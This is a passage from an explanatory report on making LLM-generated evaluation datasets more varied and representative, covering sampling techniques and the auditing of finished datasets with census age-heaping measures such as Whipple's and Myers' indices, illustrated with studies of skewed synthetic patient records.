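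The aims conflict once the dataset closely matches the population. In a 1,000-item test with realistic shares, a group that makes up 1 percent of customers gets about ten items. If the tested model fails on half of them, the margin of error for its failure rate in that group is roughly 30 percentage points. In a 100-item test, the group has a 37 percent chance of not appearing at all. Giving five groups 200 items each would reduce the margin to about seven points, but the overall score would no longer describe the bank's typical customers unless the designer reweighted the items.

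Equal coverage is practical for only a few attributes at a time. Five age groups, two sexes, 12 regions and nine occupation groups already make 1,080 combinations, more than the number of test items. Even among the million Korean personas, Bae found 89,215 in groups of fewer than five people with the same sex, age band, province, education and occupation.

The Korean dataset's female machine operators would distort an estimate of how well an assistant serves the real workforce, but they would be useful for testing whether it assumes that machine operators are men. A designer who needs both results can set a minimum number of items for each important group and fill the rest in proportion to the population. The program should then log its probability of selecting each item, because the weights for a population-wide score depend on those probabilities.

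## Getting more variety from the generator itself

A program can draw a customer's age from a census table, but no table lists every plot, complaint or turn of phrase that a test item could contain. The generator has to supply those details, so researchers have looked for ways to make its answers more varied. Most of these methods change only the prompt or the sampling settings, but some need a second model or access to the generator's weights.

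### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Raising the temperature is the easiest thing to try, but it barely weakens a very strong default. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the name Marcus a probability of 99.9 percent and ten other names 0.01 percent each. Marcus is then 9,990 times as likely as each of the others, and at a temperature of 1.5 it is still 464 times as likely.

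Much higher temperatures would bring out the other names, but they also bring out tokens that make no sense. The last column of the table assumes a vocabulary with 50,000 such tokens, each with a probability of one in a trillion:

| Temperature | Marcus's share of names | Other names per 1,000 | Nonsense among all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 | under 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 97.9% | 21 | 0.05% |
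| 2 | 90.9% | 91 | 4% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 500 | 96% |

If every token carried the same risk, a 300-token item written at temperature 1.5 would have about a one in seven chance of containing nonsense. Top-p truncation at 95 percent would prevent this, but it would also remove all ten of the other names.

Evstafev (2025), in *The Paradox of Stochasticity*, asked three small models for imaginary people at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Of the 889 people, 68.4 percent were named John or Jane, and 70.4 percent had the surname Doe or Smith. John and Jane were the most common first names at every temperature. The 330 trials produced 315 Johns, 293 Janes, 314 Does and 312 Smiths, about one of each per trial, so a typical response probably contained a John Doe and a Jane Smith.

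Evstafev's experiment shows how strong the defaults were, but it did not test temperatures above 1, and settings below 1 only make a model's most likely outputs more likely. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models kept writing similar stories and free-form answers even at high temperatures.

Raising the temperature adds more variety when the model's defaults are weaker. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer open-ended questions eight times each. On average, 4.7 of the eight answers were distinct at a temperature of 0.6, and 5.6 at 1.0.

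### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who linked mode collapse to raters' typicality bias, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling that needs only a new prompt. The developer asks the model for several answers, usually five, in one response, with a probability for each. The developer can keep them all or have a program pick one using the stated probabilities. The prompt can also restrict the answers to those with a probability below, say, 10 percent, and lower limits produce more variety.

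Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a set of responses with their probabilities, is based on the idea that each kind of request has its own most typical response. A request for one joke about coffee gets the most typical coffee joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a mixed set that resembles the jokes in the training text. In one example, the researchers requested stories beginning "Without a goodbye". The three stories they print from the ordinary prompt all begin with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold. The stories from verbalized sampling were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at a club.

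Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In the poem test with Tülu 3, it raised the preference-optimised model's diversity score from 10.8 percent to about 30 percent, or two thirds of the base model's score. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the smaller models lost more quality.

Much of the gain from verbalized sampling may come from requesting several answers at once, as in batch generation, rather than from asking for probabilities. Human raters scored pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for a plain request for five jokes and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the plain request for several at once averaged 2.07 and verbalized sampling averaged 2.39.

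*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable result for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o gave 92.8 percent of the valid answers when simply asked for all of them, and 77.6 percent with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 92.4 and 89.3 percent. A developer should therefore try asking for a plain list before also asking for probabilities.

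Verbalized sampling can also make simulated users more realistic. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom another model tried to persuade to donate to charity. With this method, the donations were distributed more like those of real participants, although the simulated users still wrote in a more complex style than people did.

More realistic frequencies don't always suit a test. When the researchers asked for US states, the average stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. A test with customers from every state might instead need equal numbers of customers from each, or numbers proportional to population. Asking only for unlikely answers also moves the frequencies away from those of the training text.

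### Borrowing randomness from a coin or a string

Two other methods aim for exact frequencies. In rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, a program proposes values from an easy distribution and keeps only some of them. If *P*(*x*) is the target probability of a value and *Q*(*x*) is the probability of proposing it, the chance of keeping it is:

A(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / [*M* × *Q*(*x*)]

Here *M* is the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), which ensures that no chance exceeds 1. For a target of 30 percent heads from a fair coin, *M* is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The program keeps every tail and three in seven heads, so the results contain three heads for every seven tails.

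*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called verbalized rejection sampling. A program tosses a fair coin, and a language model reads a description of the coin's distribution and the target distribution, then accepts or rejects the result. The researchers tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 100 percent and collected 100 results for each. Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by an average of 20 percentage points when it chose the results directly, and by 6 points with verbalized rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points by chance.

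The improvement is surprising because the model still has to make some random decisions. The method works partly because many decisions are no longer random, such as accepting every tail in the example above. When the researchers removed the coin's randomness by always proposing the same result, the average error was 12 points. The new prompt therefore accounts for part of the gain, and the coin's randomness accounts for much of the rest.

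The model can still get the random decisions wrong. In one published example, with a target of 75 percent ones, it correctly calculated that it should accept a zero one time in three, but then rejected the zero because a third is less than a half. A model that always reasoned this way would never produce a zero. The method is also poorly suited to rare outcomes. For a 1 percent target, direct sampling is better by the researchers' formula unless the model's error is below about one percentage point.

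Verbalized rejection sampling has little use in building a dataset, because a program that can toss a fair coin can also toss a biased one directly. The method also needs up to twice as many model calls as values. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external sampler is better when one is available, and they designed the method for settings where the model cannot use other tools.

Misaki and Akiba prompt the model to write a random string and then use it to make its choice. For example, to choose among three options, the model could write "k7Q" and add up the characters' standard computer codes, 107, 55 and 81, to get 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which could stand for the first option.

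Adding up many characters evens out the model's preferences for particular ones. Suppose the number of options *m* is prime, the string has *n* independent characters, and each character's remainder has a total variation distance *d* from an even spread. The distance for the final choice is then at most:

½ √(*m* − 1) × (2*d*)ⁿ

With three options, ten characters and a distance of 0.2 for each character, the limit is below 0.0001. The characters a model writes are not independent, but the researchers prove a similar result for dependent characters and a more elaborate calculation.

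They tested the method by requesting 100 choices at a time and comparing the frequencies with the target. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, in thousandths, with 0 being a perfect match.

| Source of the choices | Coin with 30% heads, plain request | Coin, with a string | Nine uneven options, plain request | Nine options, with a string |
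|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | – | 13.7 | – |

GPT-4o's score of 117.3 is what a model would get by answering tails every time. When DeepSeek-R1 used the string, it came close to matching an ordinary random number generator. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often got the arithmetic wrong, and some larger models used only the string's first character, which brought back the bias.

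The string also works for open-ended requests, unlike rejection sampling. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.2 distinct answers out of eight, compared with 5.6 at the higher temperature, and the answers were about as useful. For most questions, the model listed possible answers and used the string to pick one. For creative tasks, it more often wrote a template and used the string to fill in several parts.

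The model still writes the list, so choosing evenly from it can't add variety that the list lacks. If every complaint on the list concerns a lost card or a late payment, using the string to choose will never produce one about a bereavement. A program could supply the string instead of the model, which would make it easier to log. Misaki and Akiba found that an external random string also helped, though less than the model's own string when the target distribution was uneven.

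### Drafting with a base model

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa et al., 2025) combines the variety of a base model with the reliability of an instruction-tuned one. The base model sees three examples and drafts each item. The instruction-tuned model then corrects each draft separately and is told to keep its basic idea.

In most of the tests, the base model's drafts were more varied than the tuned model's. When 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models wrote school maths problems, the average similarity between problems was 0.42 for the tuned version and 0.31 for the base version. In another test, the models wrote messages for online discussion groups and chose the group themselves. In 500 messages, the tuned model used 14 of the 20 groups and the base model used 19. Correcting the drafts in the second step barely changed their similarity.

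To measure quality, the researchers mixed each generated item with three real ones and asked a strong model to find the worst. The base model's items were usually easier to spot, and the corrections made them harder. Items from some sets were picked less often than chance would predict, because typical items can look better than unusual real ones. Discarding every item that fails this check could therefore remove some of the variety again.

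The method failed to add variety on a programming task, where the base model copied phrases from its three examples. Its drafts had an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the tuned model. The examples need to be varied too, and the developer should check the drafts for copying.

A small model learned more from the corrected drafts of maths problems than from problems written by either model alone. It solved 29.8 percent of a standard test after training on the corrected drafts, compared with 17.8 percent after training on the tuned model's problems. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the same method for evaluation datasets but did not test this. Parikh found that base models favour some of the same words as their tuned versions, so the drafts will still contain defaults.

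Developers with access to a model's weights can also edit them. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) identified the weights that mattered more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise", and strengthened them. In a study with 720 human raters, six edited models gave more original and surprising answers on average, but their suggestions were less useful.

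### What happens when a favourite name is banned

A developer who notices too many customers called Elara might simply forbid the name. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this and several other remedies. Between May and July 2026, they had 20 models and model variants write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Their main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name:

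C = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *c*ᵢ is the number of characters with name *i*, and *N* is the total number of named characters. The researchers split the sum into two parts, the first for names that made up at least 2 percent of a model's characters under the ordinary prompt and the second for all other names. If a ban just replaces the old overused names with new ones, the first part falls and the second rises.

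When the prompt banned each model's 20 most frequent names, repetition of those names fell from 7.0 to 0.2 percent, but repetition of other names rose from about 0.2 to 1.4 percent. Google's Gemma 3 had named 68 characters Tiber, and after the ban it named 44 Hemlock. Ministral 3's most common name changed from Elias, with 30 characters, to Veyra, with 42. Overall, the ban still reduced repetition by about three quarters.

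Some displacement is unavoidable. If the banned names have a total share *b*, and the model otherwise behaves as before, the share of any other name rises from *p* to *p*/(1 − *b*). For example, banning names that made up 75 percent of the total would raise another name's share from 5 to 20 percent. The ban can also change how the model behaves. Llama 3.3 rarely named its characters until it received the list of forbidden names, and then it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

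A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models. The most successful method had the model write each story with placeholders and then suggest five sets of names with probabilities. A program kept a running count of names and rejected any set containing a name that had reached 2 percent, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. It then chose the remaining set with the highest stated probability.

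| Method | Chance that two characters share a name | Real first names, English | Real first names, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52% | 43% |
| Ban on 20 names | 1.6% | 20% | 9% |
| Placeholders and verbalized sampling | 0.8% | 43% | 39% |
| The same, with a running count | 0.4% | 44% | 42% |

The last two columns give the share of characters whose first name appears in an official register. The ban pushed the models towards invented names, which would make a test with ordinary customers less realistic. Verbalized sampling with placeholders produced most of the improvement, but without a running count it did not track the names used in earlier stories. In one model's run of 209 stories, Elara remained the most common name throughout, at 9 to 12 percent of characters.

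The count also treated Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, so a first name could keep returning with new surnames without counting as a repeat. Counting only first names raised the final figure from 0.4 to 1.0 percent. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt.

Varying the names does not make the plots more varied. In separate runs without the pictures or word lists that normally guided the stories, the plots became more alike regardless of how the researchers chose names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest applying a running count to phrases and other details, but they have not yet tested this.

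### Combining several generators

Dividing the work among several models helps only if they have different favourites. Suppose *k* generators each write an equal part of a large dataset. Let *W* be the average chance that two characters from the same generator share a name, and *B* the average chance for characters from different generators. The chance for the whole dataset is:

C = *W*/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) *B*

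With *W* at 7.3 percent, five generators with no names in common would reduce the chance to 1.5 percent. If *B* were 4 percent, five generators would reduce it only to 4.7 percent, and adding more would never bring it below 4 percent. Overlap is common. In the fiction study, Elara, Elias or Leo was among the three most frequent names for 16 of the 20 models and variants.

Mixing generators should work better for details on which they differ, such as the political lean of their questions. Even then, the result is only an average of their habits. Generators that lean in opposite directions could balance each other, but the dataset would still be skewed if they all leaned the same way.

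### More variety or the right distribution

More variety can even move a dataset further from its target. In this invented example, a bank wants the complaints in a test to have the same mix of subjects as its real complaints:

| Subject | Real complaints | Plain prompt | Prompt for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Payments | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Logging in | 10% | 5% | 25% |
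| Bereavement | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| Effective number of subjects | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Total variation distance from real complaints | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Prompting for variety more than doubles the effective number of subjects but also raises the distance from the target from 0.20 to 0.35. The character names have the same problem. Mozo Quesada and colleagues aimed to reduce repetition rather than match real name frequencies, and their strictest method repeats names less often than human fiction does.

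The more varied set is still the better starting point, because the developer can select a subset with the right proportions. If 1,000 complaints were spread evenly over the four subjects, the bank could keep all 250 about cards and enough of the others to make a set of about 417. The plain set contains no complaints about bereavement, so no selection from it could match the target.

Selection requires categories that someone can label, and it cannot supply a plot that the generator never wrote. For open-ended details, a sensible approach is to request small batches from a capable model, count the results as they arrive, and select items to fit the target. The table compares the methods on the evidence so far:

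| Method | Cost | Access needed | Gain in variety | Fidelity to a chosen target | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Almost none | Sampling settings | Small for strong defaults | Poor | Garbled text at high settings |
| Verbalized sampling | Low if the developer keeps every answer | Prompt | 1.6 to 2.1 times in creative writing | Tends towards training-text frequencies | Mainly in smaller models |
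| Verbalized rejection sampling | Up to twice the calls | Prompt and a fair coin | Only among listed options | Fairly good, but weak for rare outcomes | Not measured |
| Random string | Longer responses | Prompt and a capable model | From 4.7 to 6.2 distinct answers in eight | Good for listed options, unknown for open text | Little |
| Base-model drafts | Two calls per item | A base model and a tuned model | Large, except where the drafts copy examples | Untested | Little after correction |
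| Edited weights | Setup for each model | Open weights | Moderate | Untested | Less useful answers |
| Ban on favourite names | One third more tokens | Prompt | About 77% less repetition | Poor | Many invented names |
| Placeholders and a running count | 3.3 times the tokens | Prompt and a program | About 95% less repetition | Repeats names less than human fiction | Slightly fewer real names |
| Several generators | Extra setup | Several models | Depends on shared favourites | An average of their habits | Depends on the weakest model |

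## Auditing a finished dataset with methods from census work

Careful prompts and good sources of values make a skewed dataset less likely, but the developer still has to check the finished set. Demographers do a similar check after census interviews are over, when they have to judge from the counts alone how many people gave the wrong age. Their tests are easy to run on a synthetic dataset, but a dataset in which everyone is 34 can get the top rating on the best-known test.

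### Why people round their ages

In the 2001 census of the Indian state of Kerala, 334,060 men gave their age as 40, but 170,663 said 39 and 130,898 said 41. Real populations rarely change that sharply from one year of age to the next, so many of the men must have rounded their age. Demographers call this kind of excess "age heaping", and it usually affects ages ending in 0 or 5.

The United Nations Population Fund's *Training Manual on Demographic Techniques*, published for students in India, uses Kerala as its main example. Rounding of ages is most common where many people cannot read or do not know their exact age, but educated people do it too, and interviewers add errors of their own. After 0 and 5, the most common final digits of reported ages in developing countries are 2, 4, 6 and 8. This clustering on certain digits, called heaping, persisted in Kerala despite high literacy, and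 the manual attributes its persistence to culture.

Other people misstate their ages deliberately. An unmarried person may claim to be younger, a young man may lie to avoid conscription, and older people in India often add years. Heaping can also follow a calendar. In China's 1990 census, Han Chinese ages heaped at 38, 50 and 62, the ages of people born in a Year of the Dragon.

These errors matter because governments use ages to plan schools and health programmes, and the errors accumulate when demographers project a population forward. Economic historians also use the errors, because heavy rounding of ages suggests that a past population had little schooling in numbers.

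### Whipple's index

The usual measure of age heaping is Whipple's index, named after the American George Chandler Whipple:

W = 500 × (people aged 25, 30, 35, …, 60) / (everyone aged 23 to 62)

The range from 23 to 62 contains 40 ages, eight of which end in 0 or 5. If nobody rounds, about a fifth of the people have one of those eight ages, and the index is 100. If everybody rounds to a multiple of five, it is 500. These are the counts for men in Kerala in 2001:

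| Age | Men |
|---|---|
| 25 | 288,938 |
| 30 | 351,745 |
| 35 | 319,850 |
| 40 | 334,060 |
| 45 | 292,502 |
| 50 | 248,960 |
| 55 | 195,029 |
| 60 | 190,961 |
| Total at these eight ages | 2,222,045 |
| All men aged 23 to 62 | 7,721,521 |

The index was 500 × 2,222,045 / 7,721,521, or 144. For women it was 151. Ten years earlier, the figures were 165 and 173.

Dividing Whipple's index by five gives the percentage of people aged 23 to 62 whose reported age ended in 0 or 5. The UN Statistics Division's *Table 1c* lists five quality bands for the index. The examples below come from the division's *Whipple's Index by sex and urban/rural residence, 1985 - 2023*.

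| UN quality band | Index | Example | Ages ending in 0 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate | under 105 | Japan 2020, 100.7 | 20% |
| Fairly accurate | 105 to 109.9 | United States 2020, 105.9 | 21% |
| Approximate | 110 to 124.9 | Mexico 2020, 117.1 | 23% |
| Rough | 125 to 174.9 | India 2011, 171.0 | 34% |
| Very rough | 175 and over | Bangladesh 2001, 299.5 | 60% |

India's index had been 290.3 in 1991, so its age data improved greatly in 20 years. Heaping remains common in some recent censuses, such as Egypt's in 2017 (196.0) and Nepal's in 2021 (148.9). It also varies within countries. Egypt's index was 208 for women and 184 for men, and India's in 2011 was 181 in the countryside and 153 in towns.

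### Myers' index covers every final digit

Whipple's index misses people who round to an even number or favour 8. Myers' blended index compares the share of each of the ten final digits with 10 percent.

A simple count of final digits would be misleading, because deaths make most populations smaller at higher ages. There are usually more people aged 30 than 39, and more aged 40 than 49, so 0 would look popular even if nobody rounded. Myers' solution is to count twice, once starting at age 10 and once starting at age 20, and to combine the counts with weights that cancel most of this advantage. For final digit *d*:

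B(*d*) = (*d* + 1) × S(*d*) + (9 − *d*) × T(*d*)

Here S(*d*) is the number of people aged 10 + *d*, 20 + *d*, 30 + *d* and so on, and T(*d*) is the same count without the first of those ages. The index adds up how far each digit's share of the blended total lies from 10 percent, and halves the result:

M = ½ Σ |100 × B(*d*) / ΣB − 10|

The table shows the calculation for men in Kerala, with counts in thousands:

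| Final digit | Counted from age 10 | Counted from age 20 | Weights | Blended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,929 | 1,635 | 1 and 9 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 1,021 | 760 | 2 and 8 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 1,429 | 1,102 | 3 and 7 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 1,165 | 850 | 4 and 6 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 1,142 | 829 | 5 and 5 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,672 | 1,382 | 6 and 4 | 13.7% |
| 6 | 1,108 | 825 | 7 and 3 | 9.0% |
| 7 | 1,019 | 735 | 8 and 2 | 8.4% |
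| 8 | 1,346 | 1,000 | 9 and 1 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 904 | 629 | 10 and 0 | 7.9% |

Four digits are above 10 percent, by 4.6, 0.5, 3.7 and 1.5 points, and the others fall short by the same total. The index is therefore 10.3, which is the total variation distance between the final digits and an even spread, as a percentage. Rodríguez interprets it the same way in *Digit Preference*, course material from Princeton University, as the share of people who would have to change digits to even out the counts.

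Rodríguez's example from the 1990 Philippine census shows how much blending matters. In a simple count, 12.6 percent of ages ended in 0, and 1 and 2 also looked popular. Blending reduced the share of 0 to 11.3 percent and put the shares of 1 and 2 slightly below 10 percent. The index was 1.9, about half of what the simple count would have given.

Myers' blended index can range from 0 to 90, according to Templ in *Myers' Blended Index of Age Heaping*, the documentation for a statistical program. It reaches 90 when every age ends in the same digit.

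### A perfect score for a collapsed dataset

The designers of these indices assumed that the people were real and that most errors came from rounding. A generator's ages can be wrong in ways that rounding never produces. The table shows both indices for five invented sets of 1,000 bank customers. The last column gives the total variation distance from the bank's real customers, of whom 30 percent are under 35, 40 percent are 35 to 64, and 30 percent are 65 or over.

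| Ages in the dataset | Whipple's index | Myers' index | Distance from real age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 0 | 90 | 0.70 |
| All 35 | 500 | 90 | 0.60 |
| 800 aged 42 and 200 aged 45 | 100 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 50 at each age from 40 to 59 | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Real ages, rounded to the nearest five | 500 | 80 | about 0.04 |

A dataset of a thousand customers who are all 34 scores 0 on Whipple's index, which measures heaping on ages ending in 0 or 5. That puts it in the "highly accurate" band, which covers any score under 105. The UN Statistics Division notes that values below 100 indicate the opposite of heaping, but its bands have no lower limit. Real censuses rarely score low enough to need one. The island of Tristan da Cunha is one of the few exceptions. It scored 55.2 in 1987, but it has only a few hundred inhabitants, so each person moves the index by a few points.

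A low index is a realistic possibility for model output, since Ansari's tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten. A developer should therefore treat an index far below 100 as a fault. This check would still miss the third dataset, which has only two ages but scores exactly 100.

Myers' index detects the problem in the first three datasets but gives a perfect score to the fourth, which has no customers under 40 or over 59. The last dataset scores badly because the final digits of its ages are very uneven, but nearly all of its customers are in the right age group, so the flaw would hardly affect most tests of a banking assistant.

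When a dataset records dates of birth, the developer can miss heaping and Whipple's index may not detect it. The UN Statistics Division excludes censuses that derive ages from the year of birth when people tend to round that year. A generator that favours the birth years 1980, 1985 and 1990 would produce customers who turn 46, 41 and 36 in 2026, and the index would be low. The developer should count the final digits of the values the generator wrote, rather than ages calculated from them.

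Both indices are also noisy in small datasets. With *n* people aged 23 to 62 and no rounding, the typical error of Whipple's index is 200/√*n*, or about 6 points for 1,000 people. About one in five datasets of that size without rounding would score above 105 by chance, so the narrower UN bands are unreliable there. Myers' index never quite reaches 0 in a random sample, and by chance it averages about 120/√*n*, or about 4 for 1,000 people and 8 for 250.

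### Five hundred British patients

Veenhuizen and O'Malley used GPT-3.5 and a small model that their paper calls GPT-4-mini, both now old, to generate two sets of 250 imaginary British patients without specifying demographics. They published enough counts to audit both sets. They did not try to correct the models, because they wanted a baseline for judging later improvements.

As with the final digits, the total variation distance is the sum of the excesses over the target, which here is the 2021 census of England and Wales:

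| Age | Census | GPT-3.5 | Excess | GPT-4-mini | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 29.1% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 25 to 29 | 6.5% | 2.8% | – | 5.2% | – |
| 30 to 34 | 7.0% | 6.4% | – | 19.2% | 12.2 |
| 35 to 39 | 6.7% | 59.2% | 52.5 | 2.4% | – |
| 40 to 44 | 6.3% | 9.2% | 2.9 | 0.8% | – |
| 45 to 49 | 6.4% | 22.4% | 16.0 | 70.8% | 64.4 |
| 50 to 59 | 13.7% | 0% | – | 1.6% | – |
| 60 and over | 24.4% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
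| Total excess | | | 71.4 | | 76.6 |

The distances are 0.71 and 0.77. A random sample of 250 people from the census would differ from the full census by about 0.10 by chance. About 190 of GPT-4-mini's 250 patients would have to be in a different age group to match the census.

A medical school might reasonably want only adults, but leaving everyone under 20 out of the target reduces the distances only to 0.66 and 0.73. Hospital patients tend to be older than the general public, so a comparison with real hospital records would probably look worse.

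Whipple's index can't be calculated from these figures because it needs single years of age. Every five-year band starts with a multiple of five, so the published counts are compatible with any index from 0 to 500. For grouped data, demographers can use the age ratio, which divides the size of a group by the average size of the groups on either side and multiplies by 100. In Kerala, the ratios for men lay between 88 and 113. GPT-4-mini's ratio for ages 45 to 49 is 7,080, because that group has 177 patients and its neighbours have two and three. The ratio is undefined for ages 65 to 69, where the group and both of its neighbours are empty.

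The names were even more concentrated than the ages. GPT-4-mini used eight first names and three surnames, in nine combinations. It called 186 patients John and 43 James, and gave 211 of them the surname Smith. Two randomly chosen patients had a 58 percent chance of sharing a first name. GPT-3.5 produced 104 combinations but still called 113 patients John, so the chance of two patients sharing a first name was 21 percent or slightly more.

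Names also determined the results for sex, because the researchers inferred each patient's sex from the first name. Of GPT-4-mini's patients, 232 (92.8 percent) were men, and 229 of those men were named John or James. An audit that reported names and sexes as separate findings would count much of the same fault twice.

For ethnicity, the researchers used a classifier that estimates how people with a given name describe themselves in the census. It estimated that 74.4 percent of GPT-3.5's patients were White British, exactly the census figure. But it found nobody in eight of the other ten groups, and those eight make up 13.6 percent of the population. A developer who checked only the largest group would have missed this. There were too few names from GPT-4-mini for the classifier to produce an estimate.

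Some defaults appear only in details that nobody planned to count. Veenhuizen and O'Malley had an image generator draw the 18 most common patients, and none of the portraits showed obesity, tattoos, piercings or an unusual hairstyle. Obesity can be a clinical sign, so its absence could matter in a medical test.

### Odd digits in an invented clinical trial

Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes how the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023 to fabricate a clinical trial, to show how easily someone could do it. In the fabricated data on 300 patients with an eye disease, one type of corneal transplant worked better than another. A real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both.

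The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, examined the data at the request of the journal *Nature*. Too many of the ages ended in 7 or 8. Whipple's index would not have detected this, because a surplus of 7s and 8s lowers the index, which is read as a lack of heaping. Some patients' names did not match their sex, and patients' eyesight before surgery was unrelated to their eyesight afterwards.

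*Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* reports further faults in the dataset, which Matthias Wjst obtained from its creators. An unusual number of patients were 17, some operations took place at weekends although the surgery was not urgent, and no values were missing, which is very unlikely in real records. But Wjst did not expect a strong relationship between eyesight before and after the operation, so the two reviews disagree about whether its absence is a fault. Settling the question would take real patient data, because an auditor with only the dataset can show that two columns are unrelated but not whether they should be related.

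Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 12 datasets from GPT-4o in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, because a single dataset could be a fluke. The datasets failed 103 of 304 tests. All 12 had weekend visits, names that did not match the patients' sex, and almost no correlation between the study variables. Nine had ages that were inconsistent with the dates in the data, and seven had repetitive final digits.

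The researchers then wrote detailed instructions based on these faults and had a customised GPT-4o generate 12 more datasets. These failed only 14 of 304 tests, and four of the datasets passed all of theirs. Developers can improve an evaluation dataset in the same way, by adding the results of one audit to the instructions for the next version. They should then add new checks, because a generator that follows instructions about weekends and final digits may still have defaults that the instructions do not mention.

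### Varied wording and the same patients

An audit also has to examine combinations of attributes. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 short descriptions of American patients. They used ten versions of the prompt for each of 18 medical conditions and ran each version 100 times per model. They then compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures for the same condition.

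The wording varied from text to text. The researchers compared pairs of texts by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.35, and fewer than one pair in 1,000 scored above 0.8. A developer who checked only for duplicates would have approved the dataset.

Compared with the real figures, o3-mini's descriptions overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1's by 31. The researchers counted a difference of more than 20 points as serious, and they found one for at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study found such differences in 12 of 18 conditions with GPT-4, so the newer models were no better, although the two studies did not use identical prompts.

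Both models also overrepresented whichever sex was in the majority for a condition. This would be expected if a model chose the most typical patient in every call. If 60 percent of the people with a disease are women, the model would choose a woman each time, and the dataset would contain no men. The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its answers supports this explanation, though the sample of 20 cases is too small to establish the cause. In those cases, the model often mentioned that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but never cited a rate.

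Errors in opposite directions can cancel when an auditor looks at one attribute at a time. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 1,000 cases for each of 15 heart and circulatory conditions. The share of men was too high by an average of 19 percentage points in 11 conditions, and the share of women was too high by an average of 17 points in the other four. Across all 15,000 cases, men would therefore be overrepresented by only about 9 points, although the average error within a condition was about 18.

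Checking each condition separately shows where the dataset would mislead. Men made up 93 percent of GPT-4o's heart-attack patients, compared with about 61 percent in US records. They made up 90 percent of the older GPT-4's heart-failure patients, though the real share is about half.

### Why the census corrections do not carry over

One of the two usual ways demographers correct heaping is to report wider age bands, so that a man of 41 who claims to be 40 is still in the right band. Bands such as 38 to 42 work better than 40 to 44 because they put the heap in the middle and also keep most people who rounded up in the right band. Conventional five-year bands leave some errors in place, as they did in Kerala.

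The alternative is smoothing, which spreads a heap over nearby ages. A simple method replaces the count at each age with an average of five:

corrected P(*i*) = [P(*i* − 2) + P(*i* − 1) + P(*i*) + P(*i* + 1) + P(*i* + 2)] / 5

Any five consecutive ages include exactly one that ends in 0 or 5, so every five-age average includes one heap and four ages that are undercounted because some people reported a rounded age instead. For men aged 40 in Kerala, the correction lowers the count from 334,060 to about 224,000.

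UNFPA also describes a stronger method for poor data, which averages whole ten-year groups and gives the middle one double weight:

corrected group = (group below + 2 × group + group above) / 4

Smoothing can remove real features of a population as well as errors, and UNFPA advises using the original counts where possible. Smoothing also makes the quality indices useless, because smoothed data will always score well on Whipple's index, even if the ages are inaccurate in some other way.

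Both corrections assume that each reported age has a true age close to it. The man who said 40 is a real person of perhaps 39 or 41, and the census counted him. An invented patient has no true age. A generator that made someone 47 did not misreport a patient of 71, and the 71-year-old does not exist anywhere in the dataset. Applying the stronger method to GPT-4-mini's 250 patients shows what goes wrong:

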